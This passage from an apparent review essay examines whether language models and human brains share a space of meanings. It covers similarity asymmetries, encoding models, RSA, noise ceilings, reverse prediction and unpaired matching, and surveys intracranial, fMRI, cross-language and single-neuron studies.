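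This shows that asymmetric behaviour does not rule out a spatial memory, but it is weaker as evidence for one. The rule improved two of the three models tested but did nothing for LSA, and the two improved models predicted the direction of the asymmetries only about as well as a simple count of how common each word is. Also, if behaviour depends on the space plus a rule, distances can't predict behaviour until someone specifies the rule.

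The triangle cases look more like changes of context. "Asteroid" goes with "belt" and "belt" goes with "buckle", but these are two kinds of belt. The comparison of Cuba with its two partners likewise switches from geography to politics. If a space gives a word a different position in each context, "asteroid" can be close to one position of "belt" and "buckle" close to another, without "asteroid" and "buckle" having to be close to each other.

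The rest of the problem also arises with language models whenever researchers measure similarity by cosine, which is symmetric by definition. But a language model can also answer questions about similarity, and its answers need not be symmetric. In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on Tversky's 21 pairs of countries, using 96 combinations of model, wording and randomness. They counted a combination as human-like if it gave a significantly higher rating when the less prominent country came first, and no significant difference when both orders were presented together. Nine combinations met both conditions, but about five would meet the first by chance at the 5% significance level they used, so these models, which are now several generations old, showed little sign of Tversky's effect.

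Tversky objected to using distance to measure similarity, but learned representations can be compared without it. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) builds a differentiable version of his similarity formula into deep networks, so that they can be trained with it.

### Comparing one person's space with another's

From the 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland argued for state-space semantics, in which a concept is a position or region in the space of a brain's neural activity. On this view, two people share a concept if it has a similar position in each brain's activity space.

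In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that positions in two spaces can be called similar only if the spaces have the same axes. If the axes are neurons, no two people have the same axes, or even the same number of them. If each axis is instead whatever its neurons represent, such as size or hairiness, the theory needs a way to tell when two people represent the same thing, which is what it was supposed to provide.

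Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered in 2000 that one can compare the distances between points instead of their positions. Suppose one mind uses the toy vectors from earlier, with dog at (2, 1, 0), wolf at (2, 2, 0) and car at (0, 1, 3), and a second mind has the same axes in reverse order. The second mind's dog is at (0, 1, 2), and the cosine between the two dog vectors is only 0.2. But in both minds dog is 1 unit from wolf and about 3.6 from car. All the distances match, and one can check this without knowing what any axis stands for. Laakso and Cottrell trained small neural networks to classify colours, using different codes for the input and different numbers of internal units, and the networks ended up with similar patterns of distances. Representational similarity analysis, now a standard way to compare brains with models, uses the same idea.

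The reply shows that such comparisons are possible, but it does not fully explain what makes a point *mean* dog. The points for three musical notes could be the same distances apart as those for dog, wolf and car, and Laakso and Cottrell could match up the points only because they knew which colour each network had been given. So if two systems are known to represent the same material, matching distances are evidence that they organise it alike.

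### Spaces in the brain

The activity of connected neurons tends to vary together, which confines their joint activity to a small part of the space it could otherwise fill. Neuroscientists call this part a neural manifold. The clearest example comes from the cells that track which way an animal's head is facing. As a mouse turns through a full circle, the joint activity of these cells traces a ring, and the position on the ring corresponds to the direction of the head.

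A 2014 experiment by Patrick Sadtler and colleagues suggests that manifolds can predict what an animal can learn quickly, as well as conveniently summarize its neural activity. Monkeys moved a cursor using signals recorded from their motor cortex. The team first measured the manifold of activity patterns that occurred naturally, then changed how the activity controlled the cursor. The monkeys adapted within hours if the new control scheme needed patterns from that manifold, and much less well if it needed patterns outside it.

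These examples concern movement and direction, but in 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Timothy Behrens looked for a space of concepts. They relied on grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal reaches places spaced regularly in a triangular grid across the floor. The grid has six main directions, 60 degrees apart, and earlier brain scans had found a slightly stronger signal when people moved along one of them through a virtual landscape.

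Constantinescu and colleagues replaced the landscape with drawings of a bird whose neck and legs could each grow or shrink. Neck length and leg length are the two axes of a "bird space". When a bird changes shape, it moves through this space in a direction set by the ratio of the two changes. People learned which birds went with which symbols, then lay in a scanner and watched birds change shape. The signal again rose and fell six times over the full circle of directions, both in the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are common, and in regions such as the medial prefrontal cortex.

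This is good evidence that the brain can reuse a code for physical space to organise something abstract. But fMRI cannot detect grid cells directly, and the experimenters designed a space with two axes and trained people on it. The result does not establish that people's ordinary concept of a bird, which includes feathers, songs and eggs, is coded this way.

### What language models add

The general idea of a latent space is not new. By 1997 psychologists had proposed that meanings are points in a space, that a machine can learn the space from text, and that human knowledge might work this way. By 2016 neuroscientists were also using spaces of their own. Anything new must come from what the spaces of language models contain and how the models use them.

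The clearest addition is that language models represent words in context, whereas LSA stored a single vector for "belt" whatever the sentence. Language models also cover a wider range of content. Osgood's space covers emotional tone, Gärdenfors's theory works best for the senses, and bird space covers two measurements of a cartoon bird. A language model gives any sentence a position, which depends partly on word order. This may or may not be enough to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge about sentence structure.

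Enthusiasts also stress that nobody designed the space. That is a real difference from the semantic differential, but LSA's space was not designed either.

A less obvious novelty is that a language model computes its output using its space. Researchers can therefore test what a direction does, as they did with the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Moving "mother" in Osgood's space only changes a diagram. No earlier space of word meanings allowed comparable tests on this scale.

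Similarity in language models does not match human judgments of similarity. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives examples in which people matched "cat" with "meow" while the models matched it with "rat". It tentatively suggests that people sometimes match by association where models more often match by type. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested embeddings on physical quantities, where there is a correct answer about which are close, and found much cruder errors. The similarity of two phrases' embeddings depended strongly on how similar the phrases looked on the page, and neither newer models nor larger embeddings helped much.

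These spaces also do not adapt by themselves to what a person is doing. In *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models*, Nour, McNamee and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people to tell the story of Cinderella or describe a daily routine, and embedded each statement separately as 1,536 numbers. "Cinderella wears rags" and "Cinderella wears a ballgown" had a cosine similarity of about 0.75, although they belong to different parts of the story. The statements about the ballgown and the magic carriage, which belong together, had a cosine similarity of about 0.25.

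Nour and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to convert each embedding into a point in a space with eight axes, one for each main event of the story. People paused longer before a statement that was farther from the previous one in this space, even after controlling for the distance between the original embeddings. The space was derived from a language model's embeddings, but this better map of what people were thinking needed axes made for that one story.

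## How to measure whether a brain and a model share a space

To test the shared-code claim, researchers present the same words or sentences to people and to a language model. They record the results in a brain table and a model table, each with one row per word or sentence. The brain table's columns are voxels or electrodes and the model table's are embedding dimensions, so researchers can't compare the two entry by entry. Several methods can still compare the tables, but a high score means something different for each method.

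### From a story to a prediction

Most studies use an encoding model, which learns to predict brain activity from a language model's embeddings. Researchers first choose what participants will see or hear. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, analysed recordings of 102 people who read 400 separate Dutch sentences. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, used scans of 17 people who saw 180 concepts, each in a sentence, in a cloud of related words and beside a picture. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) used stories from The Moth Radio Hour, which seven people heard in an fMRI scanner. Separate sentences give experimenters more control over what changes from one item to the next. Stories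 are closer to ordinary listening, but their meaning, grammar, loudness and speaking rate all vary together.

The researchers then run the same text through the model and save the activations. The model produces a vector for every token, while an fMRI scanner typically takes one measurement every two seconds, so researchers have to combine several vectors into one. Their method can determine which model appears to match the brain best. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) re-analysed a dataset in which each brain response covers a whole sentence. A common method keeps only the vector of the sentence's last token, which is always a full stop. With this method, models that read only from left to right outperformed models that read in both directions in 51% of comparisons. When the team averaged or summed the vectors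 instead, the figure fell below 10%.

Changes in blood oxygen also lag behind neural activity. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment* accounts for this with four copies of the embeddings, delayed by about 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The regression learns a separate weight for each delay, so the researchers need not assume that blood responds equally fast everywhere (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*). GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model that is common in this research, has 1,600 dimensions per layer, so four delays produce 6,400 predictors for each voxel.

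The regression itself is usually ridge regression. For each voxel separately, it finds the weights **w** that minimise

‖**y** − **Xw**‖² + α‖**w**‖²

- **y** is the list of the voxel's measured responses, one for each time point or sentence.
- **X** is the table of embeddings, with a row for each response and a column for each predictor.
- **w** is the list of weights, one for each predictor, so **Xw** is the list of predicted responses.
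- ‖**y** − **Xw**‖² is the sum of the squared errors.
- ‖**w**‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets how heavily large weights count against a solution.

The penalty is necessary because there are often more predictors than measurements. Ryskina and colleagues had between 720 and 1,080 responses per person for most of their material. With 1,600 predictors, ordinary regression could fit those responses exactly, including the noise, and would then predict new ones badly. Increasing α shrinks the weights. With a single predictor *x*, the best weight is Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + α). If *x* is 1, 2, 3 and *y* is 2, 4, 6, the weight is 28/14 = 2 without a penalty, and 28/28 = 1 with α = 14. Researchers choose α by trying many values on one part of the fitting data and checking the predictions on another part.

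### Testing on new material

The fitted weights must then predict responses to material not used in the fitting. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses, usually averaged over voxels or electrodes. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment* fits on nine stories and tests on a tenth story. Ryskina and colleagues split their material into five parts, fit on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set.

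An encoding model's score depends heavily on what counts as new data. One of the datasets that Hadidi and colleagues re-analysed consists of passages of three or four sentences. A shuffled split assigns sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage can end up in both. Because brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, neighbouring sentences have similar responses. An encoding model can use this similarity to predict responses without representing any meaning, and Hadidi and colleagues show that this inflates scores. A contiguous split avoids the problem by holding out whole passages. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets, only one had shuffled its data.

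The split also affects which layer looks most like the brain. Researchers usually score many layers and report the best, and *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) notes that intermediate layers have predicted brain activity particularly well in many studies. Hadidi and colleagues found the same when they held out whole passages. With shuffled splits, however, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL did best. Across the model's 48 layers, scores from the two kinds of split were negatively correlated, with coefficients between −0.60 and −0.86 depending on how the team combined the tokens.

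Picking the best of 48 layers on the test data can also inflate a model's score by chance. Nested cross-validation is safer because it chooses the layer on a separate part of the fitting data and uses the test data only once. Hadidi and colleagues chose layers on the test data to match the study they were checking, but they also chose from 48 settings for their simple comparison models. Their results were nearly identical when they made these choices on separate data.

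Researchers can also split the data by word, so that no word is used for both fitting and testing. Goldstein, Grinstein-Dabush and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language*, took one occurrence of each of 1,100 different words from a podcast, fitted a regression on 990 of them and tested it on the other 110. The regression could still succeed on a test word such as "monkey" by treating it as the same as a similar word in the fitting set, such as "baboon". To check for this, the team replaced each test word's embedding with that of the most similar word in the fitting set. The predictions became worse, so the regression was using differences between the test words and their closest matches.

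### The noise ceiling

No model can predict the random part of a recording, so a raw brain score is hard to interpret without an estimate of the best possible score, called the noise ceiling. Dupré la Tour and colleagues estimate it by presenting the test material several times and measuring what share of a voxel's variance repeats. An encoding model makes the same prediction every time, so it can explain only that share. If 36% of the variance repeats, the highest possible correlation is √0.36 = 0.6, and a raw score of 0.3 is half of the maximum.

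Researchers can also use the ceiling to choose which voxels to analyse. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment* includes only voxels whose estimated ceiling is above 0.4. This removes voxels with little to predict, but it also raises the average score and limits any conclusion to the remaining voxels.

If nobody heard the material twice, researchers can estimate a ceiling by predicting each person's responses from everyone else's. Caucheteux and King obtained a ceiling of 0.060 for fMRI this way. Their language model embeddings scored 0.048, which is 80% of the ceiling, although a correlation of 0.048 accounts for only about 0.2% of the variance in a single voxel's response. For MEG, the ceiling was 0.020 and the embeddings scored 0.041, about twice as high. Embeddings can exceed the ceiling because they contain no measurement noise, while other people's recordings do. A model that reaches this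 kind of ceiling predicts responses as well as other people's noisy recordings do, but it may not have explained everything there is to explain.

### What a linear map lets through

Encoding models are nearly always linear, meaning that each prediction is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. A linear map can therefore use only information that the embedding already contains in a simple form. A more flexible map, such as another neural network, could compute features that the language model had not represented, and a high score might then reflect the map's computation rather than the embedding.

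A linear map can still rotate a space, stretch it in some directions, and discard most of its dimensions by giving them weights of zero. For example, a hypothetical brain area might respond to every word with ten times the second number in the word's toy vector. Its response would be 10 to dog (2, 1, 0), 20 to wolf (2, 2, 0) and 10 to car (0, 1, 3). A linear map would predict these responses perfectly, and those to new words too, so the brain score would be 1. Yet the brain area would respond identically to dog and car, which are far apart in the model.

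This freedom also improves predictions on real data. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used image models to predict fMRI responses to photographs. To test each prediction, they ranked 515 photographs by how closely the measured response to each one matched it. With DINOv2, the correct photograph ranked 23rd on average when the map could only rotate the space and adjust its number of dimensions, and sixth when the map was fitted by ridge regression.

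Predicting brain activity from a model's embeddings can take few dimensions. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) restricted the regression to a limited number of directions, chosen for how well they predict brain activity. Across six models and three datasets, a regression with 1–3% of the original number of dimensions scored as well as the full one. In recordings of people listening to a podcast, this came to about 20 dimensions on average. Paris and Finn generally needed hundreds when they instead used the embeddings' principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most, so these are not the directions that best predict brain activity.

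This makes it risky to reduce the data's dimensions before fitting. Goldstein and colleagues reduced 1,600 dimensions to 50 principal components, and *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reduced the fMRI data to 100. Both steps make the regression more manageable, but they keep the dimensions that vary most, which may not be the ones the brain and the model share. Paris and Finn cannot tell why so few dimensions are enough. The recordings may contain little usable signal, or the embeddings may lack much of what the brain represents.

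According to Dupré la Tour and colleagues, a successful encoding model shows that some of the information in the embeddings is also present in the part of the brain it predicts. It does not show which information they share. Paris and Finn could recover the loudness of the speech better from the embedding directions that predicted brain activity than from the same number of principal components, even though the language models had only received a transcript. Those directions probably carry features of the text that vary with loudness.

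A high score also doesn't establish that the brain and the model share an algorithm, as Nastase and colleagues accept. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* points out that a model equivalent to the brain would predict its activity, so failure to predict it counts against equivalence, but a model can also succeed for other reasons.

### Comparing distances

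Representational similarity analysis (RSA) checks whether the distances between items agree in the two systems, as Laakso and Cottrell did with small networks. It needs no regression. The following example uses four words, which make six pairs.

| Pair | Distance in model | Rank | Distance in brain | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car–truck | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| dog–wolf | 0.20 | 2 | 0.30 | 2 |
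| wolf–truck | 0.70 | 3 | 0.75 | 4 |
| dog–car | 0.80 | 4 | 0.70 | 3 |
| wolf–car | 0.85 | 5 | 0.90 | 6 |
| dog–truck | 0.90 | 6 | 0.80 | 5 |

Four pairs differ by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation for *n* pairs is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

which comes to 1 − 24/210 = 0.89.

RSA is unaffected by rotation, because rotating a space leaves its distances unchanged, but it is sensitive to stretching and discarded dimensions. In the imaginary brain area, where the responses to dog, wolf and car are 10, 20 and 10, dog and car are at distance zero and wolf is 10 from each. The rank correlation between these distances and the model's is exactly 0, even though the same data gave a perfect brain score.

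A high value can come from a crude similarity. Suppose a model can tell animals from vehicles and nothing else, so its distances are 0 within each group and 1 between them. Its rank correlation with the brain distances in the table is 0.83, almost as high as the 0.89 of the more detailed model. A high RSA value therefore shows that two systems arrange a set of items in broadly the same way, but checking whether they also agree on finer distinctions requires comparing distances within each category.

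The result also depends on the measure of similarity. The ordinary correlation of the distances in the table, without converting them to ranks, is 0.98. Distance can also be measured in a straight line, as an angle or in some other way, and these may give different results. Ryskina and colleagues define the distance between two concepts as 1 minus the correlation between their vectors, then compare the ranks of the distances for all 16,110 pairs of 180 concepts.

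They turned to RSA partly because their encoding models had shown no strong differences among 15 language models. They suspected that choosing the best layer and tuning α separately for each test had let every model do well. With RSA, they found significant similarity to the brain for all 15, but again no clear advantage for larger models.

Noise also limits RSA. When Marcos-Manchón and colleagues compared one person's responses to the same photographs on different viewings, the two sets of distances had an average correlation of only 0.53, yet the responses were distinctive enough to pick out the right photograph from 515 in 82% of cases. Which method is better can also depend on the measure. To compare one person's brain with another's, the team tried translating both into the space of a small language model and rotating one person's space onto the other's. The language model's space gave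 a higher RSA value (0.76 against 0.63), but rotation was much better at finding the right photograph, which had an average rank of 2.7 with rotation and 7.9 with the language model's space.

### Predicting the model from the brain

A stricter test is to run the regression in both directions. In the toy example, the model predicts the brain area's responses perfectly, but those responses cannot predict the model. Dog and car both produce a response of 10, so no regression could recover the model's third number, which is 0 for dog and 3 for car. Reverse prediction reveals the parts of a model's space that have no counterpart in the recording.

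Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the procedure for image models and the visual cortex of macaques. They fit one set of ridge regressions from the model to each neural recording site and another from the sites to each unit of the model. They correct every correlation for noise by dividing it by a measure of how reliable the responses are, then square it to get the percentage of variance explained. If *F* is the average for predicting the brain and *R* the average for predicting the model, the combined score is

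2*FR* / (*F* + *R*)

This penalises imbalance. If *F* is 60% and *R* is 12%, the combined score is 20%, although their ordinary average is 36%.

Another animal's brain provides a standard for judging the model. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), which introduced the measure, reports that two monkeys' brains predict each other about equally well, but a model and a monkey's brain do not. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) also maps in both directions between a model and a brain, because that is how one would compare two brains.

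If both scores are high, a linear map can recover most of each system's activity from the other. The model units that the brain predicts well are the best candidates for a shared code. A low reverse score is harder to interpret, because the model may represent something that the brain also represents in neurons nobody recorded. Kostousov and colleagues had 168 recording sites. Their comparison between monkeys partly addresses this problem, since it has the same limited sampling. The problem is worse for language, because fMRI blends the responses to many words and could never recover every dimension of an embedding. The reverse score may also rise only because a model has become simpler. Kostousov and colleagues raised it by changing how they trained the model, and the retrained models spread their activity over fewer dimensions.

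### Matching without pairs

All the methods so far rely on knowing which brain response belongs with which embedding. If the two spaces have the same shape, it should be possible to match responses to embeddings from the shapes alone, just as someone could align two unlabeled maps of an irregular coastline.

Four words are too few to identify the correct pairing from distances alone. There are 24 ways to pair the model's four points in the table with the brain's. The correct pairing gives a rank correlation of 0.89, but exchanging dog with wolf and car with truck in one of the spaces gives a perfect 1. Even pairing the model's dog, wolf, car and truck with the brain's car, truck, dog and wolf, in that order, gives 0.89. More points make such coincidences less likely. *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025) matched ten categories between image models and language models. Ten categories have more than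 3.6 million possible pairings, and for most combinations of models, the pairing that best preserved the distances was correct far more often than chance.

With thousands of items nobody can try every pairing. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, start with a rough match and improve it:

1. They sort the points of each space into 30 clusters.
2. They pair the clusters so that the similarities among them agree as well as possible. They repeat both steps on 30 random samples and average the results.
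3. They use this rough match to guess a partner for each point.
4. They calculate the rotation that brings the guessed partners closest together, guess the partners again, and continue for 100 rounds.

The team tested this on photographs and captions, using image models and language models trained separately. On average, 15% of the captions were closer to a photograph than its true caption was. Random matching would give 50%, and CLIP, a model trained on 400 million photographs with their captions, gives 0.06%. The unpaired method typically gets the kind of scene and the broad type of object right but misses the details.

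Marcos-Manchón and colleagues applied a similar method to brains. They used scans of eight people who had looked at different photographs, and found rotations between the people's spaces without using any shared items. On 515 new photographs that everyone had seen, one person's rotated response matched the right photograph in another person's data 78% of the time. The researchers processed all eight brains with the same kind of encoder, which they concede may have contributed to the match. To compare brains with models, however, they used known pairs.

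A correct match found this way is much stronger evidence of shared geometry than a high brain score, because a rotation cannot stretch one space to fit the other and the method has no known pairs to learn from. It does not explain why the geometry is shared, and two systems could have the same broad arrangement but differ in detail. Failure is only weak evidence against shared geometry, since the search can settle on a poor match even when a good one exists. The method also returns a match whether or not the spaces are alike. Schnaus and colleagues found that it works best when standard measures of geometric similarity are high, but those measures require known pairs, so for now researchers still need some pairs to check a match.

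## What comparisons with the human brain found during language

Much of the most detailed evidence for the shared-code claim comes from recordings of epilepsy patients who listened to a single half-hour podcast with electrodes on the surface of their brains. Three studies have compared such recordings with language models in different ways.

### Responses to new words

In 2024, Goldstein and colleagues predicted brain activity for words left out of the fitting, using recordings from three patients with unusually dense grids of electrodes over the left inferior frontal gyrus. This region contains Broca's area, which has long been associated with language. The grids had 81 electrodes there in total, so the activity around each word formed a vector of 81 numbers. The predictions correlated significantly with the measured vectors in all three patients, most strongly about 200 milliseconds after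 the word began. The team found no significant correlation in the nearby precentral gyrus, which controls movement.

Two older kinds of representation also predicted brain responses to the new words better than chance. One was GloVe, which like Word2Vec gives each word one fixed vector, and the other was a list of 75 features such as part of speech, prefixes and suffixes. But a new word's own vector predicted its brain response better than the vector of the most similar word in the fitting set only when the vectors came from GPT-2. The match between GPT-2 and the brain therefore includes some information about a particular word in a particular sentence, beyond the general type of word it is.

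In the main analysis, GPT-2 received only the words before the one being analyzed, so its vector for "monkey" was its state while predicting "monkey". Including the word itself gave similar results. The regression already did better than chance 700 milliseconds before a word began. This fits the idea that listeners anticipate words, although activity left over from the preceding words could produce the same result.

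The team also worked from the brain to the model, training a neural network to turn brain vectors into GPT-2 vectors. They then checked which of the 110 held-out words lay nearest to each result. With all three patients combined, the decoder scored 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Roughly, this means that given the right word and a random wrong one, the decoder would rank the right one higher 70% of the time. That is well above chance, but far from accurate enough to read words from brain activity.

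Goldstein and colleagues conclude that the two spaces have common geometric patterns, because a linear map only reweights the model's features and cannot bend the space. If the two arrangements of words had nothing in common, a map fitted on one set of words would fail on another. This is right, but a linear map is flexible enough that the result establishes only that some directions in GPT-2's space have counterparts in this part of the brain. It doesn't establish that the same words are close together overall in both spaces. The team describe the two geometries as similar but "certainly not identical", and call for a replication with more patients.

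### Larger models, up to a point

If brains and language models use a similar code, we might expect better language models to match the brain better. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, tested this with ten patients who heard the same podcast. They analysed 160 electrodes, in eight of the patients, whose activity GloVe vectors could predict. The models they tested ranged from 82 million to 70 billion parameters, and the newest was Llama 2.

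Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the brain score by about the same amount. The gains stopped at around 7 billion parameters, and one model with 66 billion did worse. To check that differences in training text didn't explain the trend, the team compared four models trained on the same text, with between 125 million and 20 billion parameters. The larger ones did significantly better than the smallest at about a third of the electrodes. The trend also held when the team reduced every model's vectors to 50 numbers, although all the scores fell.

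One weakness is that each model's score at an electrode was its best across all layers and time points. The smallest of the four models has 12 layers and the largest has 44, so the largest had more chances to score well by luck. Ryskina and colleagues, who studied single concepts with fMRI, found no clear advantage for larger models.

Beyond 7 billion parameters, the models kept getting better at predicting the podcast's text, but no better at predicting the patients' brain activity. Hong and colleagues suggest that the largest models have mastered rare constructions, which hardly occur in a 5,000-word story. In support, they found that scores rose as they used more of the podcast, so a longer recording might reveal further gains. Alternatively, very large models may improve in ways that have no counterpart in the brain.

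The layers that best match the brain also change with model size. In the smallest of the four models, brain scores peaked about three quarters of the way through the layers, while in the largest, most electrodes best matched a layer in the first quarter. Hong and colleagues think that early layers build up a general representation of the text and later ones specialise in choosing the next token. If so, any code that a large model shares with the brain is mostly in its early layers.

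### Layers and milliseconds

A language model processes a word through a fixed sequence of layers, while a brain processes it over several hundred milliseconds. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) asked whether the brain's processing follows the same order as the layers. For each of the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, they fitted encoding models at 161 moments, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after, and noted the moment with the highest score.

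In the inferior frontal gyrus, early layers predicted brain activity best near the start of the word, and later layers predicted it best later. The correlation between a layer's number and the time when it predicted best was 0.85. This is much higher than a typical brain score, but it measures whether the layers peak in the right order, regardless of how well any of them predicts brain activity.

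| Region | Electrodes | Rank correlation between layer and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex | 28 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.94 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.80 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.96 |

The sequence also lasted longer in some regions than in others. In the temporal pole, the first layer peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last about 400 milliseconds after. The team obtained similar results with Llama 2.

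The team tested whether the layers track the timing of brain activity merely because they shift gradually from representing the previous word to representing the current one. They made 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending GPT-2 XL's first and last layers in different proportions. The real layers tracked the timing significantly more strongly than the artificial ones. The team also tested the traditional linguistic sequence, from speech sounds through word parts and syntax to meaning. These representations predicted brain activity less well than the model's layers, and their peaks did not follow the order of the sequence. This was only one version of the traditional account, and the team invite others to try better ones on the same data.

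I would put less weight on the size of these correlations than on their direction. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so 48 layers amount to far fewer than 48 independent observations, and any two quantities that both rise or fall steadily will correlate strongly. The two studies of model size and timing also both report 1,339 implanted electrodes, with the same split between the hemispheres, so they are better seen as two analyses of one dataset than as independent confirmations.

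The model passes a word through 48 separate layers, whereas the brain's sequence unfolded within a single region. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues suggest that a stack of recurrent networks, which update their own state repeatedly, might resemble the brain more closely.

### Across languages

Translating a story changes its sounds, its grammar and much of its word order, but keeps most of its meaning. If an encoding model fitted to English speakers' brain activity also predicts Chinese speakers' brain activity, it must be using information that translation preserves.

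Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used fMRI scans of 49 English, 35 Chinese and 29 French speakers listening to *The Little Prince* in their own languages. The team paired each group with a version of BERT trained only on that group's language. BERT is an older language model that uses the words both before and after a given word as context.

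They first compared the models with each other. They used half of the book's roughly 1,650 sentences to find the rotation that best aligned one model's space with another's, then checked whether the remaining sentences lined up. The correlation averaged 0.115 above that of untrained models, and reached 0.154 in the later middle layers. So models that have never seen each other's language share a modest amount of structure.

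The team then fitted an encoding model to each listener and tested its predictions on people who had heard the book in another language. The predictions worked in nearly all the same brain areas as they did within a language, and the maps of within-language and across-language scores correlated at 0.974. The across-language scores were slightly lower overall, with significant drops in the early auditory cortex and superior temporal gyrus. Those regions process speech sounds, so one would expect scores there to fall when the language changes.

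De Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2026) ran the test with the most languages, in *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain*. They studied the language network, a set of mostly left-sided frontal and temporal areas that respond to language but little to other tasks. They combined existing scans for 12 languages with new scans for nine more. According to their preprint's abstract, as reposted by Lifeboat, the existing scans came from 24 people (an average of two per language) and the new ones from 27 (an average of three).

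The team's earlier conference paper, *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (2025), describes the procedure, which used 20 multilingual language models of eight types. For the first 12 languages, the team fitted encoding models on all but one language and predicted brain responses in the one left out. The predictions were better than chance even when that language came from a different family.

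The second part is more convincing because the material differed as well as the language. The team fitted encoding models on older English datasets, some from people who read isolated sentences and others from people who heard stories, then predicted the responses of people listening to passages in the nine new languages. In Zada's experiment, everyone heard the same events in the same order, which might have helped predictions carry over for reasons unrelated to the meaning of individual sentences. A shared order of events cannot explain why models fitted on isolated English sentences predicted responses to passages in other languages. Word length and word frequency did not explain it either.

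The two teams' results differ on whether related languages have more similar codes. De Varda's team found no evidence that similarity in grammar or sound explained how well predictions carried over between languages. Zada's team tested listeners' encoding models on embeddings of the book in 57 other languages, all from one multilingual model. Germanic languages predicted brain activity best for English speakers, and Romance languages did for French speakers. But the multilingual model places related languages close together, so this pattern may reflect the model more than the listeners. The translations also came from the English text, and the pattern did not appear for Chinese.

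Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) describes fMRI scans of people who read stories in both English and Chinese. Each person's brain represented meaning in largely the same way in both languages, but finer details differed depending on which language they were reading.

These experiments make a good case that speakers of different languages share part of a code for meaning, and that language models capture some of what they share. It is harder to say how much. All the scores in de Varda's conference paper were reliably above chance, but a small effect can be reliable. Tuckute (2025) describes the linguistic representations that people share as a two-dimensional space, whereas a language model has thousands of dimensions. If people share so few dimensions, a model could predict the shared part of their responses well even if most of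 its own structure were unlike anyone's.

### Single neurons

Surface electrodes and voxels cannot show whether individual neurons behave as a population code requires. Recordings from the hippocampus, best known for its role in memory, now provide some evidence.

In *LLM-based study shows how brain cells encode the meaning of words*, the Russian journalist Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) describes an experiment published in *Nature Neuroscience*. Ten epilepsy patients listened to recorded stories while fine wires in the hippocampus measured the activity of single neurons. The neurons' responses reflected the meanings of words even after the researchers accounted for sounds and grammar. Each word produced a pattern across the whole group of neurons, as Nastase and colleagues would predict, and no cell stood for a single word.

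Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, found that the hippocampal response to a word also depends on the words before it. The influence of each earlier word correlated with the attention weight a language model gave it. This evidence is unusual because it concerns a step in the computation, not only the resulting vectors. But it is still a correlation, and two quite different systems could both give more weight to recent words, for example.

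These findings seem to conflict with *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, in which cells that responded to a person or place hardly ever changed their response when the story changed. The researchers pooled the cells and could decode which person or place a story was about, but still not which of the two stories it was. Perhaps the two studies measured different kinds of context. The sense of "bank" depends on the last few words, whereas a character is the same person from one story to the next, so a useful memory system might well track the nearby words and ignore the story. A language model's vectors mix both kinds of context, so if the hippocampus keeps only one, its solution differs from the model's.

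The hippocampus may also encode meanings independently of language. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* describes recordings of neurons in four people fluent in English and Spanish. Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* explains that the population of neurons preserved the relationships between concepts from one language to the other, rather than using one cell for both "dog" and "perro". This similarity of geometry is the stronger kind of match that the shared-code claim needs, but here it is between two languages in one brain. The researchers also compared the neurons with multilingual BERT.

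*Experiment shows the hippocampus goes on processing speech and predicting words* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news report, describes recordings in which hippocampal neurons kept responding to language under general anaesthesia. If the brain can build representations of words while a person is unconscious, finding them is not enough to show that the person is thinking about what the words mean.

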